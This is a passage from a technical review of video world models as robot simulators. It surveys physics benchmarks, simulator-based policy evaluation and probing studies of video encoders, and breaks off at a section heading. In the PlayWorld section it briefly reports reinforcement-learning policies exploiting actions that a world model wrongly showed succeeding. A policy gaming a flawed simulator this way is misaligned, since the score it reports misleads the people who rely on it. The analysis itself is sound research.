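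Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators on simulated two-dimensional scenes in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene combined a red ball with four of eight kinds of object, and the test used combinations absent from training. When the researchers raised the number of training combinations from 6 to 60, the share of videos that people judged physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. SSIM rose only from 0.943 to 0.951. LPIPS improved more clearly, from 0.082 to 0.062, but an engineer could not infer the rate of physically abnormal videos from either score.

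### Accurate inside the training range, poor outside it

In the same study's best-known experiment, which was simpler, Kang and colleagues simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball thrown sideways. They trained generators of several sizes on up to three million of these videos. Each generator had to continue a video from its first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed. The researchers then tracked the balls and computed the average difference between generated and true velocity.

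For the ball at constant speed, the best-trained large model had an error of 0.012 when speed and size were within the training range. Tracking the balls in a perfect video gives an error of 0.010, so the model was almost as accurate as the test could measure. Outside the training range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after three million.

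The wrong videos resembled the nearest training cases. A model trained only on fast balls sped up slow balls. When its training data also included mirrored videos, with balls moving the other way, it sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. Another model saw only red balls and blue squares in training. When given a red square, it turned the square into a ball, and it made this kind of change in all 1,400 such tests. Colour had the most influence on which training case the model imitated, followed by size, velocity and shape.

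Gaps inside the training range caused much less trouble. If the missing speeds formed a narrow band with training examples on both sides, the model usually produced the right speed. It also usually got collisions right when the missing combinations of speeds were surrounded by training examples. A test set for a robot should include actions slightly beyond the recorded range, such as a faster approach or a wider miss, because testing only on recordings from the middle of the range will make the model look better than it is.

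These models were small and trained from scratch on simple shapes, so the numbers are weak evidence about the large generators of 2026. It is still a useful guess that a robot simulator will fail the same way, by imitating the closest training example. If nearly every grasp in the training data succeeds, the closest example to a narrow miss is a success, so the simulator may show the miss as a successful grasp.

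### Physics scores of current models

Physics-IQ, a widely used benchmark, compares generated videos with films of 66 real experiments, including ones with dominoes, liquids and magnets. The model receives a description of the set-up and a starting image, or in some cases a few seconds of video, and generates the next five seconds. A program then compares where, when and how much things move in the two videos, and measures the pixel difference between them. Because results vary even when a real experiment is repeated, Physics-IQ includes two takes of each one and uses the agreement between them as the highest score a model can be expected to reach.

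Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark and found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test videos. Another common fault, in 59 videos, was movement unrelated to the experiment. They repaired both and introduced a score for each video,

s = ¼ [ min(1, r₀/v₀) + min(1, v₁/r₁) + min(1, v₂/r₂) + min(1, v₃/r₃) ]

where v₀ is the pixel error between the generated and the real video, and v₁ to v₃ measure how well their movements overlap. Each r is the same quantity for the two real takes. A video that matches the first take as closely as the second one does scores 1.

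With these repairs, the six models tested in spring 2026 scored between 25 and 35 out of 100. xAI's Grok Imagine Video led with 34.8, and Cosmos3-Nano, the smaller of NVIDIA's two models, reached 29.1. The record on the original benchmark was 62.6 at the time, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the prompts and scoring rule differ. The repairs also dropped Wan 2.2 from first place to third, partly because some of its earlier score had come from the unrelated movement. A lead of a few points on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model predicts physics better than another.

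The audit also shows why test results should be dated. On the original benchmark with the original prompts, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025 and 12.7 in April 2026. Users of a model that runs on a company's servers may not know when its behaviour changes.

Comparing a generated video with one real film penalises it for showing a different but equally possible outcome. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring relationships that must hold in any correct video. For a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v under gravity g, the distance is R = v²/g and the greatest height is H = v²/(4g), so H/R = 1/4. Because speed and gravity cancel, a program can check this ratio by measuring both lengths in pixels. The benchmark has 40 such tasks. A vision-language model first checks that the necessary objects and events remain visible, which gives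 a consistency score C. The measurements give a physics score P. The total is 0.15C + 0.85P, but P counts only if C is at least 80.

The best of eight models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 out of 100 in October 2026. NVIDIA's larger model, Cosmos3-Super, scored 42.5, and the weakest model scored 18.8. All eight scored at least 93 on water levels in connected vessels. The highest score was 26 on collisions between equal masses, which are closer to what a robot needs.

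Visually consistent videos can still score poorly on physics, as the free-fall results show. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, yet the average total score was 26.6. The consistency score C was between 80 and 100 and contributed 12 to 15 of those points, so the average physics score was about 14 to 17. The measurements seem sound, because simple animations that obeyed the relevant laws scored 97.5 on average. They are less dependable for ranking two imperfect videos. The program ordered 52% of pairs as a human annotator did, while annotators agreed with each other on 57%.

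Neither benchmark uses robot actions. The prompts set up an experiment and the model continues it, so a good score is evidence of general physical accuracy but not of an accurate response to a gripper command.

### Does the video change when the input changes?

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model responds to its inputs by generating videos in pairs. Both videos in a pair start from the same real frame, taken from a driving or robot-arm recording just before an action began. Their prompts differ in one physical detail, such as gentle or hard braking, and leave out the consequence so the model can't copy it from the text. The 319 pairs vary friction, material, obstacles, or the position, force or timing of an action.

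A vision-language model judges each video separately, then judges the two as a pair. In a good pair, the two actions are visibly different, the motion diverges as physics predicts, the background stays the same, and the final outcomes differ in the right direction. The judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of decisions, and the annotators agreed with each other on 84%.

Grok Imagine, the best of nine models, passed 51.7% of the paired checks, and the four open models averaged 27.8%. These averages overstate the models' ability, because a model that ignored the prompt and produced the same video twice would still score 25%, by passing the background check and failing the other three. The check on the final outcome is more informative. Grok Imagine passed it in 45% of pairs, and the open models in 11% to 17%.

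Models can look much better when their videos are checked one at a time. For HunyuanVideo-1.5, an open model, 64% of single videos passed the physics check but only 12% of pairs did. Most failed pairs have a visible fault in at least one video, but some look flawless and still don't reflect the input. Of the 314 pairs in which both videos passed every single-video check, 13% failed the paired physics check and 8% failed the outcome check.

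Models did best when the changed detail had an obvious visual effect. They produced the right difference in outcome in 40% of pairs that varied force, 15% that varied timing, 14% that varied friction, and 7% that varied an object's mass, which can't be seen in the starting frame. The low score on timing is a bad sign for grasping, since a gripper that closes before it reaches the mug won't pick it up.

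Cai and colleagues controlled the models only through text and did not adapt any of them to the task. A simulator trained on numerical robot actions may respond better, so it needs its own paired test with changed commands. The false successes described in *BridgeV2W* suggest, however, that training on actions does not remove the problem.

### Training a simulator on failed attempts

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, Princeton University, March 2026) tested whether hallucinated success comes from the training data. The researchers let a robot arm collect its own data by playing with a few objects: a bowl with a carrot and a toy bear, two blocks, and a towel. A vision-language model proposed a task from an image of the table, such as pushing an object forward, and a VLA policy attempted it. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions because unfamiliar ones made the policy behave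 in more varied ways. The vision-language model also instructed the robot to bring back objects that drifted out of reach. The system ran for up to eight hours without supervision and collected 30 hours of data in total.

For comparison, the researchers recorded six hours of people steering the robot through successful demonstrations, and also had people play freely with the objects by remote control. They trained a separate copy of the same pretrained video model on each dataset. In one version, training began mostly with scenes that resembled successful demonstrations and gradually increased the share of unusual ones.

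The researchers tested the models on 533 clips, sorted by outcome: 98 successes, 88 missed grasps, 76 slides, 89 slips, 90 deformations and 92 collisions. They gave each model the start of each clip and the real actions, then compared its prediction with the real video. The table gives the LPIPS error, where lower is better.

| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slide | Slip | Deformation | Collision |
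|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, 6 h | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 h | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 h | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 h | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.076 |
| Robot play, curriculum | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.093 | 0.072 |

With six hours of data each, the three models predicted successes almost equally well, but training on robot play reduced the error for missed grasps from 0.080 to 0.066. Testing only on successful attempts would have shown little benefit from robot play. The models trained on human-collected data often drifted towards familiar outcomes, and their most common fault was hallucinated success. Demonstrations rarely show what happens after a badly placed grip, so a model trained on them has little data from which to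 learn that such a grip fails.

Yin and colleagues then built 18 policies of very different quality by varying the policy type and the amount and quality of training data. They ran each policy 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in each world model. For the model trained on robot play, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.88, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. The model also roughly reproduced how often each policy failed in each way.

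This is good evidence that the simulator can tell weak policies from strong ones, but weaker evidence that it can tell apart policies of similar quality. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 20 trials will typically be about 11 percentage points above or below its true rate by chance. The real measurements therefore can't reliably separate a 50% policy from a 60% one, and even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1. A high correlation is also easier to achieve when the policies vary widely in quality. Correlation doesn't detect a bias that is the same for every policy.

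The model trained on human play did worst in this comparison and often produced blurry frames. But in the replay test, it had a lower LPIPS error than the demonstration model in five of the six categories. Choosing between the two by image similarity would therefore have meant picking the worse simulator for evaluating policies.

In the last experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning inside the world models to improve weak policies. These policies had been trained on five to ten demonstrations, for tasks such as taking a carrot out of a bowl and folding a towel. The researchers rewarded each step by how much it increased an estimate of task progress, and tested the resulting policies in 20 real trials each. Training in the robot-play model raised real success rates by up to 65%, though the paper reports this gain relative to the original policy in one place and relative to training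 in the baseline model in another. The policies also coped better with new starting positions and learned to recover from mistakes, for instance by scooping up an object.

Training in the demonstration model brought smaller gains and became unstable. The policy began to exploit actions that should have failed but that the model did not show failing, and its real success rate fell. According to an appendix to the paper, however, policies in several runs with baseline models learned actions that made no sense in reality but scored well in the model, and these policies still often worked on the real robot. The researchers suspect that the situations in which those actions scored well never arose in reality. They also found that long training could improve the score in the model while real performance got worse, and they recommend using real trials to decide when to stop. They don't report how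 many runs had each outcome, so the evidence shows that exploitation can be harmless or harmful, but not how often each occurs.

### Ranking policies in a Veo simulator

Google DeepMind ran a larger test, with more than 1,600 real trials. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict four camera views from a starting image and a list of robot poses. They ran eight versions of a VLA policy for a two-armed robot in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the simulator and in reality. People judged whether the robot succeeded in each eight-second rollout.

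The simulator ranked the policies well, and predicted success rose steadily with real success. To measure errors in the ranking, the researchers used the mean maximum rank violation,

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[policies i and j are in the wrong order]

where n is the number of policies and Rᵢ the real success rate of policy i. The last factor is 1 if the simulator reverses the two policies and 0 otherwise, so each policy contributes the real gap in its worst reversal. If the simulator swaps two of eight policies with real success rates of 70% and 50%, and makes no other mistake, the MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2)/8 = 0.05. A low value does not always mean a correct ranking. If all eight policies lie within five percentage points of each other, the MMRV can't exceed 0.05 even when their order is completely reversed.

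The researchers also used an image editor to create unfamiliar scenes, then rebuilt them with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and a new object to pick up the most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, though over only a few conditions. When the researchers compared five policies under each kind of change, predictions closely matched real results for new backgrounds and extra toys. With new objects, all the policies did badly, and the simulator's predictions hardly distinguished them.

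Predicted success rates were too low throughout, whereas the Princeton models trained on demonstrations tended to show too many successes. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the simulator, so a correction that works for one can make another worse. Choromanski and colleagues report that contact with small objects is still a weakness, and show a rollout in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

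The researchers also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour that would be risky to test with people present. In one rollout, the robot, told to grab a red block quickly, touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. The policy behaved the same way when the researchers recreated these scenes with props. A simulator can therefore uncover real hazards, but a safe rollout is weaker evidence because the simulator may have failed to show the harm.

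### Causes and untested actions

A wrong rollout doesn't show what caused the error. Suppose a generated mug rises although the fingers closed beside it. The model may have placed the fingers a centimetre too far to the right, or it may have placed them correctly but still generated the lift that appears in most training clips. Better data on hand positions would help in the first case and more recordings of failures in the second, but the frames can look identical. Changing the command shows whether the action has any effect, but not where in the network the prediction went wrong.

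Tests also provide little evidence about actions unlike the ones tested. If 100 replayed failures produce no hallucinated success, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is still about 3%. That limit holds only for failures drawn in the same way as the test cases, and reinforcement learning can move a policy away from those cases, as with the snatch.

Even a recording of the right scene can't settle what a different action would have done if something unseen affected the outcome. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the example of a boat pushed by a current. It contains a proof that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't, on its own, work out the result of another action under the same hidden disturbance, however much data it has. Often the recorded result can fill the gap. If action a led to the outcome y, and the model predicts f(a) for that action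 and f(a′) for the alternative, the estimate is

y′ ≈ y + f(a′) − f(a)

Suppose the model predicted that a push would move the boat 10 metres, but the current carried it 13. If the model predicts 6 metres for a gentler push, the corrected estimate is 13 + 6 − 10 = 9 metres. In four simulated environments, predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in outcomes without this correction and 86–96% with it. The correction assumes that the action and the disturbance are separate forces whose effects combine smoothly. Grasping probably violates that assumption, since a finger that passes two millimetres from the mug exerts no force on it.

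## Finding physical quantities inside video encoders

A video encoder such as V-JEPA 2 produces no rollouts to watch, so researchers fit probes to its activations and look for the layer at which the probes can first recover a quantity such as speed. Most of this work is on V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the missing features of a video, and VideoMAE, a family of encoders that learn by predicting the missing pixels.

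### One probe for every layer

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. It uses videos rendered in a physics simulator, so every quantity is known exactly. Each clip shows one ball from above, moving across a bare, frictionless floor. In 392 clips of 16 frames, the ball moves at constant speed, with every combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. In another 280, it starts at rest and accelerates at one of five rates. Because every direction occurs with every starting position, a probe can't use the starting position to predict the direction.

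The researchers ran each clip through the frozen encoder and stored the activations of every layer. V-JEPA 2 Large, the version they studied most closely, has 24 layers and represents each token with 1,024 numbers. They averaged these numbers over all tokens in a clip and fitted a separate linear probe to each layer. Direction needs a special output because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but very different numbers. The probe therefore predicts two values:

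(sin θ, cos θ) ≈ W h + b

The usual score for such a probe is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's predictions explain on clips not used to fit it. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Physics scores may rise with depth only because deeper layers make many things easier to read. To check this, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to tasks that need little or no motion, such as naming the object in a still image or counting the objects in a scene. If scores on these tasks rise at the same depth as the physics scores, the rise isn't specific to physics.

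### Possible and impossible videos

Speed and direction are single numbers, so researchers use IntPhys to test something closer to physical understanding. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) built it with a game engine and described it in *IntPhys 2019*. A model has to give a plausibility score to each video in matched sets of possible and impossible events. According to *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020), the test has 12,960 clips in three blocks, one each for objects that vanish, objects that change shape, and objects that jump from place to place. Half of the impossible events happen in plain sight and are fairly easy to detect.

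A typical set has four videos. In the two possible videos, a screen rises in front of a ball and drops to show the ball still there, or rises in front of an empty floor and drops to show the floor still empty. In the two impossible videos, the ball disappears behind the screen, or a ball appears where there was none.

A linear probe can't solve this set if the encoder processes each frame separately. Let s₁ and s₀ be the probe's scores for an opening with and without a ball, and e₁ and e₀ its scores for the two endings. The possible videos then score s₁ + e₁ and s₀ + e₀, and the impossible ones s₁ + e₀ and s₀ + e₁. Both pairs have the same total, so the possible videos can't both score higher than the impossible ones. A linear probe can solve the set only if the encoder has already combined the opening with the ending.

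The same sums show why engineers must never split a set between fitting and testing. If they fit the probe to three videos so that the two possible ones score +1 and the impossible one scores −1, the fourth video, which is impossible, must score 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3. That is the highest plausibility score in the set. Splitting a set can therefore push accuracy below 50% purely because the videos are matched.

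The training videos supplied with IntPhys show only possible events. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) explains that a model trained on impossible videos could learn to recognise them by some statistical feature unrelated to physics. The original use of the test avoids this risk by measuring surprise, which is the error in a model's prediction of how a video continues. The error should be larger for the impossible version. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, picked out the plausible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs with this method and no further training. It scored 62% on InfLevel, a similar benchmark.

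A plausibility probe lacks this safeguard because researchers have to fit it to labelled examples of possible and impossible videos. Its accuracy shows that the encoder's activations differ between the two, but that difference may have nothing to do with physics. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the encoder tracks hidden objects, and V-JEPA 2 loses track of some of them in more direct tests.

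### A sharp change a third of the way in

In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the IntPhys probe is right about 50% of the time, which is chance. About a third of the way through the network, its accuracy rises to between 85% and 95% within a few layers. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaks shortly after it and declines towards the output. The rise comes at the same depth for all three blocks of IntPhys, and VideoMAE-v2 has a similar one. Detecting shuffled video frames also shows a similar rise, but object counting, image classification and ordinary video classification do not, which suggests that the change concerns how events unfold in time.

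Probes can read speed and acceleration from the early layers, but direction becomes readable only in this zone. A plausible reason is that speed can be estimated from how much a patch of the image changes, while direction requires comparing the patch with its neighbours. In early layers, information about direction is scattered across the frame, and a probe fitted to one half of the image does poorly on the other. In V-JEPA 2 Large, single patches begin to carry the direction between layers 7 and 8, counting from 0, and probes then work in parts of the frame they were not fitted to.

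These results are for one ball on an empty floor. When the researchers fitted probes to videos of several objects moving and colliding, the rise came at about the same depth, but the probes explained at most about a third of the variation in an object's velocity. A robot's camera usually sees scenes like these, so a near-perfect result with one ball may not carry over to a cluttered table.

### Why direction is hard to change

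To find out how widely the encoder spreads a quantity across its activations, Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe, removed the directions it used, and fitted a new probe to what was left. They repeated this until the probes failed. For motion direction, they could fit 40 to 50 probes in the emergence zone and up to 80 near the output. Each probe uses two dimensions, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. Plausibility took between 7 and 20 dimensions, depending on the layer and the cut-off.

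They then tried to change the encoded direction. They replaced the part of the activations that the probes read with values for which every probe would give 90 degrees, and left the rest unchanged. They checked the result with a separate probe fitted to other videos. Before the change, its readings were on average 83 degrees from the target. Changing the dimensions read by one to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, and changing those read by 20 probes reduced it to 12 degrees. In language models, by contrast, researchers can often alter a behaviour by adding a single vector.

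Checking the result with a separate probe is a sensible precaution, since the probe used for steering would indicate success by design. But a probe reading can only show that the direction information in one layer was overwritten, not that the encoder's later layers or its predictor respond to the new value.

The researchers also tested whether plausibility and direction share dimensions, and found no more overlap than chance predicts. If direction takes up k of the d dimensions in the activations, a random vector has on average a fraction k/d of its squared length inside them. In the middle layers k ranged from 66 to 136 and d is 1,024, so chance predicts an overlap of 6% to 13%. The measured overlap was 7% to 13%. The angles between the subspaces, 69 to 75 degrees, also match chance. The angle θ between a random vector and a k-dimensional subspace satisfies cos²θ ≈ k/d, which gives 69 degrees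 for k = 128. The angles between plausibility and speed are larger, 80 to 83 degrees, because speed takes up fewer dimensions. The probes for plausibility and for motion therefore read unrelated parts of the activations.

### Blocking attention between neighbours

In the emergence zone, some attention heads (the units that pass information between tokens) begin to concentrate on tokens nearby in space and time. The tokens form a 14 by 14 grid of patches at each of eight time steps, each covering two frames. Joseph and colleagues tested whether this local attention matters by blocking it only in the zone.

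| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | IntPhys accuracy | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of these | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 13 patches and 6 time steps | below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

The fourth row is the most informative. Blocking nearby patches or moments alone hardly affects direction, but blocking both almost destroys it, while image classification loses less than a point. The encoder apparently computes direction in more than one way, all of which rely on comparing neighbours. The damage is specific to direction only when the blocking is mild, since image classification also fails once almost all attention is gone. Even the blocking in the fifth row is less local than it sounds, because a limit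 of three time steps out of eight removes more than two thirds of all pairs.

This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a probe alone. Motion direction and plausibility share a mechanism, although their probes use different dimensions.

### Does the encoder contain a physics engine?

A conventional simulator stores a few numbers for each object, such as its position and velocity, and uses the same numbers for every calculation. If an encoder worked this way, direction of motion should occupy few dimensions, and judgments of plausibility should use those dimensions. Joseph and colleagues found neither and conclude that their results "argue against compact physics-engine state variables". Another view is that the encoder has learned a collection of rules, each useful for certain tasks, which share some of the computation but no common record of the scene.

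A video world model might draw on a common record of an object's velocity for all its predictions, or use separate rules for each kind of prediction. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the model for planning. If the record is shared, an engineer who has confirmed that the model tracks a mug's velocity could expect its predictions about collisions and falls to use the right velocity. Otherwise, the engineer would need to test each kind of prediction separately.

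The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Imagine a simulator that tracks velocity, predicts where the ball should be, and stores the mismatch with what it sees as a separate number,

u = |x_seen − x_predicted|

A plausibility probe would read u, and a direction probe would read the velocity. The two could occupy completely separate dimensions even though the simulator calculates u from the velocity. The lack of overlap therefore shows that plausibility is not a weighted sum of the direction features, but earlier layers could still have computed it from them.

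A compact quantity can still occupy many dimensions. A dial with a hundred lamps, each lit when the hand is near, uses a hundred numbers to record one angle. Joseph and colleagues found something similar in the encoder. Individual neurons respond most strongly to particular directions, which together cover the whole circle. Because the direction is spread over many dimensions, an engineer could not set it by adjusting one or two of them.

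A more decisive experiment would change the encoded direction and check whether V-JEPA 2's predictor moves the ball accordingly and whether the plausibility reading also changes. If one edit changed both correctly, the encoder would have a common record that both rely on, however many dimensions it took. The study also leaves out contact, forces and long chains of events, which determine whether a grasp succeeds. It covers only encoders, and video generators may store the same quantities differently.

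### Steering plausibility along a probe direction

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports that a single vector can control plausibility. The experiment used VideoMAE-base, a small encoder with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. Alam fitted plausibility probes to IntPhys videos, then added a multiple α of the layer 5 probe's weight vector w to every token. The probe classified every test video as impossible at α = 5 and as possible at α = −5.

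Most of this result follows from arithmetic. If the same probe reads the changed activations, its output before conversion to a probability is

w · (h + α w/‖w‖) + b = w · h + b + α‖w‖

A large enough α will therefore produce any verdict, even with a probe fitted to random labels. Alam also added the vector at each of the other layers and found an effect at layers 0 to 5 but none at layers 6 to 11. Alam took this as evidence that the physics is located in and before the emergence zone. But the probe that measured the effect is at layer 5, and information in the encoder flows only forwards, so a change at layer 6 or later could not have reached it. Adding the vector at layers 0 to 4 isn't guaranteed to have an effect, so the effect found there shows that the change survives a few layers of processing.

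The probe is weak. Its accuracy was 70.1% at layer 5 and 69.8% at layer 0, a gap far smaller than the sampling error of nearly three points for 288 videos, so there is no sign of a step like the one in V-JEPA 2. Whenever a probe scored below 50%, Alam reversed it and reported 100% minus the score, on the grounds that probes can pick up a reversed direction when there are so few videos. But a split that separates matched videos would also produce scores below 50%, and the paper describes a split balanced by category without mentioning matched sets. A score of 30% caused by such a split would be reported as 70%.

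Alam also found that plausibility is at exactly 90 degrees to motion direction, and presents this as a cleaner separation than the 69 to 83 degrees in V-JEPA 2. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the angle between two vectors and the second is the angle between a vector and a subspace with dozens of dimensions. Two random vectors with 768 entries are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, whereas the angle between a vector and such a subspace is smaller. Showing that the plausibility vector controls the encoder's physics and not just the probe's output would require feeding the changed activations to VideoMAE's own decoder and checking whether it fills in different pixels, which Alam lists as future work.

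### Other encoders and harder videos

*IntPhys* has become too easy for the best models, so its successor, *IntPhys 2* (2025), has 1,416 videos with more complex scenes, more realistic occlusion and sometimes a moving camera. Two teams fitted linear probes to V-JEPA 2 on this benchmark and reached opposite conclusions.

Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found no physics signal in V-JEPA 2 or VideoMAE-v2 on *IntPhys 2*. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen video from one class scores higher than one from the other. At every layer, both models stayed near or below 50%, the AUC expected from guessing. The same method detected camera motion, such as panning and zooming, with an average AUC above 90%, and the best results came at 60% to 70% of the network's depth. Probes for abnormal events in general reached 62% to 68%, and the best layers for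 V-JEPA 2 were deeper still.

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, found a clear signal in the same family of encoders. They counted a scene as correct only if both possible videos scored higher than both impossible ones. Four videos can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those meet this condition, so guessing would score 17%. Linear probes scored 39% on V-JEPA 2 and 51% on VideoMAE-v2.

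Part of the disagreement may come from how the probes were scored. AUC compares videos from different scenes, so a dim room or a busy background can shift the scores of all four videos in a scene and hide a small difference between the possible and impossible ones. Ranking videos within a scene removes these shifts. The splits may matter even more. Punzo and colleagues kept all four videos of a scene together, while Musa and colleagues describe a 70/30 split balanced by class but don't say whether it kept scenes intact. Several of their validation scores are between 43% and 46%, as would be expected if the split separated videos of the same scene. Some of their probes even had an AUC below 30% on the videos used to fit them, which points to a problem with the fitting. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the physics is missing.

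Punzo and colleagues also compared linear probes with attentive probes, small networks that receive all the tokens in order and can relate one moment to another. Besides *IntPhys 2*, they used MVP, a collection of 4,943 pairs of similar videos with opposite answers. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. The table gives the share of scenes or pairs that the probes got right using the best layer.

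| Encoder | *IntPhys 2*, linear | *IntPhys 2*, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6% | 58.8% | 43.2% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| Guessing | 17% | 17% | 25% | 25% |

Neither training method scored higher on both benchmarks, and larger encoders weren't reliably better. The *IntPhys 2* test had only 51 scenes, so differences of several points could easily be due to chance. V-JEPA 2's attentive score varied by about 12 points between repeated runs.

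The choice of probe made more difference than the choice of encoder, so an attentive probe may be learning the physics itself rather than reading it from the encoder. Shuffling the labels lowered the probe's score on *IntPhys 2* to between 8% and 20%, so it can't succeed by memorising the format of the test. This control doesn't show how much the encoder contributes, which would require fitting the same probe to an untrained encoder.

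Another control showed that much of the score comes from cues that don't depend on the order of events, which is a possible shortcut. In one run, the attentive probe on V-JEPA 2 ranked 78% of the *IntPhys 2* scenes correctly. This fell to 18% when every frame was a copy of a single one, so the probe needs several different frames. But it still scored 55% when the frames were in random order, and the score of the probe on V-JEPA 2.1 didn't fall. A planner needs the order of events, because a hand that closes before it reaches the mug and one that closes afterwards may pass through very similar positions.

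### Which layers to read

An encoder's last layer can be a poor place to look for physical quantities, though engineers often take features from it because it is the network's output. The last layers of V-JEPA 2 serve its training task of predicting features, which doesn't require them to keep motion in a form that a linear probe can decode.

Joseph and colleagues checked that the advantage of middle layers isn't limited to probes. They trained a new V-JEPA 2 predictor on the features of each layer in turn and measured its surprise at impossible IntPhys videos. Layers in the middle third gave the best results. This could help systems that use an encoder to judge physics. For example, *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses V-JEPA 2 to make generated videos more plausible, and Joseph and colleagues suggest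 that middle layers may work better for this than the output.

The best layer varies, however. Linear probes for plausibility do best just over a third of the way through the encoder on IntPhys, and probes for camera motion do best about two thirds of the way through. On *IntPhys 2*, the attentive probe for V-JEPA 2 worked best at the last layer, though Punzo and colleagues tested only four depths per encoder. The safest approach is to store every layer and fit a probe to each, including the last for comparison. If storage allows only a few layers, they should lie between a third and three quarters of the way through.

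The clips should show the quantity the agent depends on. For the mug, an engineer could render grasps in which the gap between finger and mug varies from a few millimetres to zero, using many mugs and lighting conditions. The engineer could then look for the layer where a probe best distinguishes contact from a near miss. With 24 or more layers, one will score well by luck, so the engineer should pick the layer on one set of clips and report its score on another.

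## Finding physical quantities inside video generators

An encoder such as V-JEPA 2 processes a clip once, so each layer has a single set of activations to probe. A diffusion transformer runs dozens of times to make one video, and its input changes from pure noise to a finished clip. Researchers who probe it have to choose a noise level as well as a layer, and decide how to produce an input at that noise level. That second choice affects what a probe can find.

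### Three ways to record activations

The method that takes the least compute is to add noise to a video whose physics is known, because the network runs only once per clip and noise level. Researchers compress the video, mix it with random noise at a chosen level τ, as in training, and store the network's activations on the mixture x_τ. The network was trained on many such mixtures, but its own sampler might never produce this one. The input also contains the whole course of events, hidden under noise. If a probe can read a ball's speed from these activations, that shows the network can recognise motion in an existing video, but not necessarily that it can generate the right motion.

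The second method runs the sampler backwards from a real video. When the network generates, each step goes from a noisier clip to a slightly cleaner one:

x_τ = x_{τ+Δ} − Δ · v̂(x_{τ+Δ}, τ+Δ)

Undoing this step exactly requires the network's prediction for the noisier clip, which is the clip one is trying to find. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, use the prediction for the cleaner clip instead:

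x_{τ+Δ} ≈ x_τ + Δ · v̂(x_τ, τ)

Repeating this step from the clean video produces a block of noise, from which the ordinary sampler rebuilds the video with minor flaws. Each step needs one pass through the network, whereas an exact reversal would need about ten times as much computation. The approximation introduces an error proportional to the step size Δ. Esmati and colleagues normally used 100 steps. When they used 20, the rebuilt video still looked faithful, but the accuracy of a plausibility probe fell from 82% to 57%, not far above guessing. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the recorded activations are sound. Adding steps until the probe's accuracy stops rising is safer, which in this case happened some way beyond 40 steps.

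The third method records the network's activations while it generates a video of its own. These activations produced the video, so nothing distorts them, and only this method captures the steps leading to a mistake, such as a mug that rises without being touched. But nobody knows the physics of the video in advance, so researchers have to generate each video in full and then measure what happens in it, for instance by tracking an object.

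Any inspection method should include the early, noisy steps of generation, because the motion may already be settled by the time the picture is clear enough to judge by eye. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) describes generation as "first shape, then details" and traces some physical errors to a flaw in how attention works during denoising.

### Reading gravity from a thrown ball

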